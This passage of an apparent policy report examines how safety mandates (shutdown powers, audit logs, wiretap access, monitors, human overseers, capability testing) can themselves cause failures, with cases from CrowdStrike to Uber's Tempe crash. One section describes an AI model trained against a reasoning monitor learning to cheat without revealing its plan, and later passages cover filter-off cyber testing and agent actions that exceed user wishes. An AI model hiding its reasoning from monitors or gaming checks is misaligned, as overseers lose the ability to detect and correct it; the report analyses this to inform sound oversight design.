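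The required equipment would also recreate the smart-meter problem, since an attacker who could forge the minister's messages could turn off data centres across the country. The exercises would help find faults in the switch, but the clause does not mention a second authoriser or a limit on how many sites one order can stop.

The protections against misuse are also weaker than they first appear. The explicit right to go to the High Court applies when officials step in because they suspect a breach of the equipment rules, not when the minister orders a shutdown. In the Lords version, the duty to tell a company about this right refers to the wrong paragraph, because new paragraphs on penalties changed the numbering and nobody updated the cross-references. That error is easy to correct. Ordinary judicial review would presumably remain available, but a court could do little for a hospital whose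 records had already gone offline.

The government's own plan is narrower. Amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister order a specified organisation to stop using, or to disable, a named supplier's goods or services if they threaten national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and allow a reasonable time for any action it requires. It could also include steps to protect essential services. The minister would normally consult the organisation and the supplier first. Such an order could remove one AI product from a power company without closing the building the product runs in, but it would be slow to stop an attack already under way.

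Ministers may want more than this. A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The journalist Elle Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government proposed another clause in October, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

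On 24 November the bill was near the end of its passage but not yet law. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records that the House of Commons was voting that day on changes made by the Lords. The shutdown power was unlikely to be in the final act because the government opposed it.

### How much to stop

A company or a government can often choose between a narrow stop and a broad one, and either can go wrong.

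| Target of the stop | What else stops | How the danger can survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One account | The customer's legitimate work | The attacker opens another account |
| One capability | Harmless requests that look similar | Someone finds a way around the filter |
| One model | Everything customers built on it | Another model can do the same thing |
| A data centre | Other customers' systems in the building | A copy of the AI system runs elsewhere |

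A narrow stop works only if someone knows the source of the trouble. At Knight, staff guessed wrong and made the losses worse, so they would have done better to shut off the whole router immediately. If a narrow stop has a one in ten chance of missing the source, and a miss would cost $50 million, the expected loss from a miss is $5 million. The broad stop is then worth using only if its extra disruption costs less than that.

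On this reasoning, the dispute over Fable 5 was mostly about how much harm a missed attack would do. A broad stop was easy to justify if the jailbreak gave attackers a cyber weapon, but not if they could get the same help from a dozen other models. There was no agreed way to settle the question, and Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A government could use such a score to decide whether to block one capability or withdraw the whole model, though it would want its own experts to check the scoring, since the companies have a financial interest in low scores.

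### What a fallback has to do

The new classifier on Fable 5 blocks only certain requests. When it blocks one, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the work can usually go on.

A fallback for a whole model or data centre is harder to provide. It has to do the essential part of the job without the stopped system, with enough capacity for everyone who turns to it at once. It also must not be subject to the same order. Opus 4.8 stayed available in June because the government named only two models, but an order against the whole company would have stopped it too. A British firm that switched to another American supplier would still depend on decisions in Washington. Mishcon de Reya thought that no British model could match Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so a fallback beyond American control would probably be a weaker model, though for many tasks that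 is much better than having none.

People also need a way to finish or undo whatever they were in the middle of, such as a trading firm's half-completed hedge. The engineers who will repair the system, whatever their nationality, need continued access to it under conditions that protect it.

The British clause would also require a data centre to report the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before it could resume operations. That condition is sensible for the AI system that caused the emergency, but if it applied to the whole building, it could keep a hospital's records offline while engineers investigated someone else's software.

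## Do required logs and monitors add ways to fail?

Engineers need to know what a stopped system did before they restart it, and they usually need a record to find out. Investigators could explain the Cruise and Boeing failures largely because the machines kept records, and nobody on the Lion Air flight survived to describe what happened.

Rules often require records, and sometimes software that watches a system while it runs. Thieves can steal a stored record, or someone with access can misuse it, usually without disturbing the machine. Monitoring software can slow or crash the machine it runs on, even if it stores nothing.

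### A record of every order

After the flash crash of May 2010, the SEC took months to work out what had happened because trading records were scattered among many incompatible systems. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to build a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order for American shares and options from the broker who first receives it, through any rerouting or change, to its cancellation or execution. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) put the volume at 154 trillion events in 2024, about ten times what the 2016 plan anticipated.

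The original plan also called for personal details of everyone with a securities account, including names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. A regulator who saw a suspicious trade could then look up the person behind it without asking the broker.

Robert Cook, in *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors*, argued that this convenience was not worth the risk, because most of the people in the database would never interest a regulator and the time saved rarely mattered. Cook runs FINRA, whose subsidiary built and operates the audit trail. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reported that the American Securities Association, an industry group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

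Critics of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) cite security failures in other systems. *The Consolidated Audit Trail and Customer PII*, from the brokers' trade group SIFMA, cited a 2016 hack of the SEC's company-filings database. InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) described an SEC employee who let her son view an open investigation in a separate case-management system, which he then posted about online. Theft from the audit trail's customer database was plausible, but these episodes don't show that it ever happened.

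An example with invented numbers shows why the worry was still reasonable. Suppose 100 brokers each hold records on a million different customers, and each has a 1% chance of a complete breach in a year. On average, thieves would steal one million records a year. A central copy would add to that risk because the brokers would still keep their own copies. If the central copy had a 0.1% chance of a complete breach each year, it would add an average of only 100,000 stolen records a year, but a single breach would expose all 100 million.

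The SEC cut the personal data in three steps. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it let them also leave out the names, addresses and birth years of most individual American investors. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) extended this to all customers and had the stored details deleted. The attribution grade for the original collection is *required*, because the SEC had specified what to collect. The exchanges could not fix the problem with a better design and had to ask for permission to collect less.

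The cuts moved some of the risk elsewhere. Regulators who need a name now ask the broker, usually through an older system called electronic blue sheets. One commenter told the SEC that a single reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of Social Security numbers in plain text. The change was probably an improvement, because requests expose fewer people than a permanent file on everyone. But a regulator that removes data from a well-guarded system should check how the data will be sent instead.

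On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same trading data, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

### Systems built for wiretaps

Hackers have broken into American telephone networks, where the law requires companies to make surveillance possible. Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994 so that police could keep carrying out authorised wiretaps as technology changed. A carrier must be able to intercept a particular subscriber's communications and deliver them to the government, while keeping everyone else's private. The Federal Communications Commission notes in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) that the law does not let police dictate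 a specific design.

In 2024 American officials disclosed that a group linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into the carriers' networks. The FCC counts at least eight American companies among the victims. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records. The FBI and CISA also confirmed two more serious losses:

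- The hackers compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics.
- They copied certain information that was subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement.

The FBI (2025) repeated these findings the following April. Nextgov's *FBI is probing ‘suspicious’ breach into bureau networks* (2026) reported that the hack had reached the carriers' wiretapping systems. But the two agencies did not say that the hackers had used those systems to listen to calls, so the popular account, in which China spied through the access built for police, goes further than the official one.

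The distinction affects how much of the harm to blame on the mandate. Carriers keep call records for billing and other purposes, so hackers could have stolen many of them even without a wiretap law. The information about court orders is more closely tied to the mandate, because it concerned surveillance that the law requires carriers to support. A foreign intelligence service could use the information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

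Carriers are *required* to be able to intercept calls, but how they build and protect that ability is *compliance design*. The protection was poor. According to the FCC, the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Biden administration officials said that minimum security practices would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese", The Record reported. Better security would still have left some risk, because an interception system must give someone access to private calls.

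The FCC tried to close this gap in January 2025, when it ruled that CALEA obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. Under new leadership, it rescinded the ruling that November. It argued that Congress had required carriers to allow wiretaps within a certain part of their networks and had not told them how to manage the rest. It also pointed to carriers' promises to patch equipment faster and tighten access. The legal argument may be right, but it leaves carriers with a firm duty to build the access, while much of the protection around it depends on their promises.

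Attackers also target the government's own systems. In April 2026, the FBI classed a breach of networks it uses to manage wiretaps as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026).

### What AI systems must record

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and help its maker monitor it after sale. For most of these systems, the Act does not list the exact fields the records must contain.

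It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which reference database was searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Such a log could be more sensitive than a list of trades, because it could show where someone was and when.

The company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.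 Europe therefore has no record yet of how these duties work in practice.

A copyright case in New York illustrates what can happen to AI logs once they exist. OpenAI had told ChatGPT users that it would remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal obligations. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to search the company's output logs for copies of their articles. At their request, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts but not business customers on the Enterprise plan.

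OpenAI objected that the order broke its commitments to users, and said it kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Its general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

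The court required the chats to be kept as evidence, not as a safety measure. No theft of the chats is publicly known, but people who had pressed "delete" had their conversations kept for a lawsuit they had nothing to do with. A safety rule that makes companies keep logs would let every later litigant seek them, even if the rule itself allowed only safety investigators to see them. The drafters would need to say what happens when a court asks for the logs, and companies would need to stop promising deletion that they cannot guarantee.

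### When the monitor stops the machine

In February 2016, a display went black during a heart catheterisation, a procedure in which doctors thread a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. The display was part of Merge Hemo, a system that shows and records the patient's vital signs. The manufacturer reported to the US Food and Drug Administration that an hourly antivirus scan had cut the connection between two parts of the system. The patient lay sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted the system. The team then completed the procedure, and the patient was unharmed.

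The manufacturer had told customers to exclude patient data and medical images from malware scans, and concluded that this hospital had not. American health-privacy rules expect hospitals to address malware but let them decide how. The hospital chose to scan those files every hour during procedures, so the grade is *compliance design* at most. This account comes from the manufacturer, which had a reason to blame the hospital, but its explanation fits the hourly scans.

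The largest failure of this kind came on 19 July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Its Falcon software watches for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where it can see almost everything and is hard for an attacker to switch off. An error in an ordinary program usually closes that program, but an error in the kernel can bring down the whole computer. The sequence was as follows:

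1. CrowdStrike sent out a small file with new instructions for recognising attacks.
2. The instructions referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20.
3. The software looked for the missing piece in memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed.
4. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction.

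CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Airlines had already cancelled flights and hospitals had postponed appointments. Technicians often had to visit a machine and delete the file by hand. If that took 15 minutes for just half of the machines, the repairs took about a million hours.

This was a common-cause failure. Rules push organisations to install such software, though how far they did so varies by customer.

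| Customer | What the rules called for | Grade for installing Falcon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US civilian federal agency | Software of this general type, under a 2021 executive order | Compliance design |
| US hospital | Procedures against malicious software, with the method left open | Compliance design |
| Shop that takes payment cards | Anti-malware protection on systems at risk, under the card industry's contracts | Voluntary, unless a law also applied |
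| Company with no such rule | Nothing | Voluntary |

Many customers would have bought monitoring software even without these rules, because ransomware is expensive. The rules also didn't require CrowdStrike to send a file to its customers around the world at almost the same moment. The company chose to do that, and although it let customers delay new versions of the software itself, it didn't let them delay these smaller files.

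Microsoft pointed to a different rule, its 2009 promise to the European Commission to give rival security firms the same access to Windows as its own security products. That was a competition measure, not a safety mandate, and Microsoft could in principle have kept its promise by moving all security software, including its own, out of the kernel.

The outage is a poor reason to stop monitoring. The officials who criticised the carriers after Salt Typhoon wanted them to watch for unusual activity, because doing so would have exposed the hackers earlier. But the outage does show why rule-makers should ask what happens to a machine when its monitor breaks before they require one.

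Windows has an optional setting that shuts the computer down if it cannot write to its security log. Microsoft provides it partly to meet government security standards that forbid unrecorded activity. The setting makes sense on a computer that holds secrets, but on one running a ventilator, a full log would cause an emergency. An attacker could also fill the log on purpose to force a shutdown.

### When a model learns what the monitor sees

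Monitoring can also fail when developers train an AI model on the monitor's verdicts. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers and flags any plan to cheat on a task. If developers penalise the model for each flag, it may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, since either avoids the penalty.

The monitor's figures can then improve more than the model's behaviour does. Imagine that a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 80. After training, it cheats in 40 tasks and the monitor catches two. Cheating has fallen by 60%, but the developers' dashboard shows a fall of almost 98%. The number of cases the monitor misses has risen from 20 to 38.

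A rule that required companies to report low numbers of flagged incidents could lead them to train models that avoid flags, even if no one meant to deceive. The rule may therefore need to keep the monitor out of training, for example by barring developers from using its verdicts as rewards or penalties. Developers could still fix the faulty task that rewarded cheating, then check the result with a second monitor that had played no part in training. A complete ban on acting on the verdicts would go too far, because developers could then do nothing about the cheating they found. The second monitor's check also becomes less reliable the more it is used. If a company tests 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it may simply have picked the version that is best at avoiding them.

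### Designs that lower the risk

Flight recorders show that a log can do a lot without adding much danger. They store data on board and work without a network connection, and the aircraft can still fly if one fails. An attacker would have to steal them one aircraft at a time. However, the owner may lose a locally stored record or be slow to hand it over. For a self-driving car or an AI system, a rule could require the operator to keep the full log and send the regulator only a short digital fingerprint of it. This reveals almost nothing about the log's contents, but an investigator who later obtains the log can use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has changed it.

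Recording fewer fields also helps, as long as people can still be identified when necessary. The audit trail does this by replacing each Social Security number with a code in two steps. The broker converts the number into a substitute and sends only that, separately from other customer information. A separate subsystem then converts the substitute into the final code, which the broker never learns. The separation matters because someone who could reproduce both steps could try all billion possible nine-digit numbers, at a million a second, and match every code to its number in about 17 minutes. Giving the secret keys for the two steps to different parties, as Britain did for its smart meters, makes that much harder. The code still links all of a person's trades, so the American Securities Association wants to abolish it. But without it, regulators would struggle to spot one manipulator using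 accounts at several brokers.

Deleting records sooner limits what a thief can take, but it can also destroy evidence. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Congress responded by requiring 25-hour recorders. A reasonable rule for AI logs would set a short normal retention period, automatically keep the relevant records after an incident, and let the rest expire.

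The simplest protection for monitors is to release updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped there. It has since adopted staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them. Staged releases make the last machines wait longer for protection against a new attack, so a company may sometimes have to move faster. Hospitals can also test a monitor alongside their clinical software before using it on patients, and keep a spare display that runs without the monitor.

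## Does a required human overseer catch the errors?

Alerts and logs prevent harm only if someone acts on them. Many safety rules therefore require a human overseer, who can catch mistakes that no programmer foresaw. But people are poor at watching for rare failures. If designers remove other safeguards because a person is watching, the system can end up less safe than it looks.

### The work that automation leaves behind

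In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine. Someone who used to run a plant by hand all day now takes over only when something has gone badly wrong, and has to do the hardest part of the job without regular practice.

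Bainbridge also noticed that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants manually. Their successors would never have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators intervene least often.

Later researchers have studied three parts of this problem:

- *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.
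- *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to take less care over warnings after seeing many that did not matter. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.
- *Loss of skill* is a decline in someone's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over.

Rarity alone makes errors harder to spot. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported in 2005, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

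### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system and put an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software and the operator were doing.

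| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and labels it a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels it a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause before any braking | Still looking down |
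| About 1 | Still pausing | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left at 39 mph |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

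Uber's engineers added a one-second pause before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and needlessly. The pause began when avoiding a crash needed harder or more sudden braking than they allowed. It gave the software time to recheck the hazard and the operator a chance to act, but the software did not alert the operator that the pause had begun. If the car still could not avoid the crash within the braking limits after that second, it slowed gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

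A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked immediately instead of pausing, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the software limited how quickly braking could increase. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

Uber also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car had no way to choose between conflicting brake commands. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

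These choices left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. According to the NTSB, an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Investigators called this a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system too little because it seldom fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

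Arizona's 2015 executive order said only that someone, inside or outside the car, should direct its movement if necessary. A person who could intervene was therefore *required*, but relying on one person for emergency braking was *compliance design*, and switching off Volvo's emergency braking was *voluntary*. An attentive safety driver would probably have prevented the crash, so it is a poor argument against having one. It is, however, a good reason not to remove other protections just because a safety driver is present.

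Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, cameras that detected when the driver looked away, and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It later sold its self-driving division. The rules changed more unevenly:

- Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018 that called for a second person, or extra training for a lone driver, in tests above 25 mph. The guidance was voluntary at first.
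- The NTSB asked Arizona to make companies submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. The state's present law, the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, asks for a licensed driver who can take over, but does not mention such a plan.
- California's 2026 rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, say that a test driver must monitor the road, supervise the car and be able to take control immediately.

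California also stopped requiring companies to report every time a test driver or the system switched off autonomous mode. The state's DMV said these counts gave little insight into safety because they included precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report takeovers made in response to a failure that affects the driving. The change removes one reason for a company to discourage its drivers from stepping in early.

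### A trader and 711 warnings

The Tempe operator got an alert too late to use it. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker got warnings in time, but far too many of them. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed that amount into the field for the number of units, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The result, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the firm's two British regulators, was a single pop-up listing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England, whose supervisory arm is the other regulator, found that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all, which the software allowed without requiring anyone to read the list first.

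The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up then showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The total was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, so the long list of warnings cannot fully explain why the trader missed the error. Traders may have become used to clicking through pop-ups.

Other automatic controls blocked or suspended most of the rest, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. An index of continental European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The trader then noticed the mistake, which cost the firm $48 million, and cancelled the order.

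Two other groups of staff should have caught the error. Eight minutes before the order, the team that monitored the firm's own trades handed over to another desk because of scheduled leave. That desk did not escalate any of the 284 information alerts the order produced. Citigroup also had an independent monitoring team, set up in 2018 because regulators required one. Its software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team emailed the desk about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. When nobody replied, the team waited four hours before following up.

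The independent monitoring was *required*, but the filter was *compliance design*. The pop-up was also *compliance design*, because the rules called for effective controls against mistaken orders without specifying how to build them. The FCA said the main missing control was a hard limit on the total size of a basket of shares, which Citigroup's New York desk had had since 2013. A hard block can delay someone with a legitimate reason to proceed, as the Philadelphia drug-order trial showed, but a desk that meant to sell $58 million of shares would hardly ever need an exception for a $444 billion basket. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's supervisory arm fined it £33.9 million.

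### Experiments on checking AI advice

Accidents do not show how often overseers succeed, because successful interventions rarely make the news. Researchers can measure this in experiments by knowingly giving people wrong advice.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received correct advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since every doctor had AI advice, part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help in those three cases rather than doctors being misled. Even so, the doctors did not catch all the errors despite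 their training.

Experience gives overseers some protection against an AI system's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, but the difference is large.

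In a 2025 observational study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for the loss of skill that Bainbridge had predicted. At four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

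Doctors may have become less watchful once they were used to the AI's help, but the study did not randomly assign anyone to use it. Even with the AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, below the earlier unaided rate. AI usually raises detection, so the patients or working conditions had probably changed too. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have had less time for each patient. The fall in detection is a good reason to run a longer, randomised study, but it does not prove that the AI weakened anyone's skills.

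The strongest evidence that people and AI can do better together comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening among more than 105,000 women in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

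| Result | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group (last row), although the difference could be due to chance. This measure matters because finding more cancers is less useful if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The trial did not test the AI by itself, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

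In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled correct answers. An overseer who improves decisions today could therefore make them worse as the AI improves. Keeping an overseer may still be justified if the AI's few mistakes are much more harmful than the overseer's.

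### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, often ask for permission before they act. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. It warned that people stop paying close attention after approving so many.

A 93% approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93%. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting a fake request that any careful user should refuse, with its command disabled, and counting how many people approve it.

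In a separate Anthropic analysis from February 2026, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to stop approving every step and watch for signs of trouble instead. This can work if they step in before the agent does something irreversible.

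The permission requests are voluntary, and Anthropic has begun replacing some of them with an automatic classifier. In the company's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Nobody has published a comparable miss rate for human users, so it is unclear whether the classifier or a person is the better check. A law requiring a person to approve every action would have prevented the change, even though there is no evidence that the person catches more.

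### Who takes the blame

In a 2022 article, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people generally cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable, because officials can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. When that decision is wrong, the blame can fall on a front-line worker instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that built it.

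Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag possible fraud, and a caseworker has to review 100 flags in an eight-hour day. That leaves less than five minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the caseworker can properly check only 24, but managers can still tell a court that a person reviewed all 100.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

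The legal aftermath in Tempe partly fits this description. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The operator was partly responsible, having broken a company ban on using phones. But Uber's managers and engineers had limited the braking, disabled Volvo's system and removed the second employee. In the Citigroup case, by contrast, regulators penalised the firm for its controls. An oversight rule need not shift blame to the operator if regulators also examine the conditions the operator worked under.

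Green does not conclude that governments should simply remove people from decisions. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. This is compatible with the main reply to his criticism, which is that oversight works when the overseer has four things:

- Enough time to check. The Swedish radiologists had fewer scans to read, whereas Waymo's remote staff had more requests than they could answer.
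- Information that can expose the error. A radiologist can examine the scan itself, but the Tempe operator got no alert until a fifth of a second before impact.
- The authority to act. Citigroup's trader could cancel the order without asking anyone, and doing so ended the selling.
- A workable error rate. Errors need to be common enough to keep people alert, but false alarms must be few enough for them to investigate each one.

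If real errors are too rare, managers can add artificial ones. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they catch.

### How Article 14 compares

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 specifies whom the organisations using these systems must put in charge of that oversight. According to the National Law Review, these duties, like the Act's logging rules, will not apply to stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, or to AI built into products until 2 August 2028.

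| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Users must give overseers the "necessary support" | How many cases one person may handle, and how quickly |
| Information | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Whether they can see evidence that does not come from the system |
| Authority | They must be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system | Whether an employer may penalise people who do so often |
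| Workable error rate | Accuracy must be "appropriate", and makers must disclose it | How many errors the overseers have to catch |

The Act is strongest on the overseer's authority. It also calls for a stop control that halts the system in a safe state, since stopping can itself be dangerous.

The largest gap is time, because the benefits office in the example could train its caseworker, give them full authority, and still assign them 100 cases a day. A regulator might argue that such oversight is not "effective", but the Act sets no numerical standard for it.

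Article 14 requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness probably won't be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to question AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person independently misses 20% of false matches, both will miss only 4%. If the second person simply agrees with the first, the pair will still miss 20%. An organisation could keep the checks separate by hiding the first person's answer from the second. Law enforcement and border agencies can be exempt where two checks are disproportionate under the law, although a false match there could lead to an arrest.

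European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that companies will use to show compliance, and they could close much of the gap by requiring a trial before a system goes into use. The system's overseers would work through a normal day's cases at normal speed, with errors planted in some of the cases, and the company would have to report how many errors the overseers caught.

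## Can required testing and approval cause harm?

Testing whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack can cause harm, because the model has to attempt one. In 2026, several such tests reached real companies and people. Planting errors in a caseworker's files to test a human overseer is safe, as long as nobody acts on the results. Approval rules can also cause harm by keeping a known flaw in use while its fix waits for review.

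### Why a realistic test is a hazard

Companies usually release their most capable models with filters that block requests for help with hacking. A test that leaves the filters on mostly measures the filters. Suppose a model could complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its filters stop 95% of those successes, so it scores three. A company that saw this score might conclude that the model needed little protection, even though an attacker who got around the filters could use it to complete all 60. Testers therefore often switch the filters off. They may also give the model internet access, since a human attacker would have it.

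These choices remove protections that would stop the model from harming anyone outside the test. The tasks also reward persistence, and testers repeat them many thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour is likely to occur. The main protection left is often the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions inside the test.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

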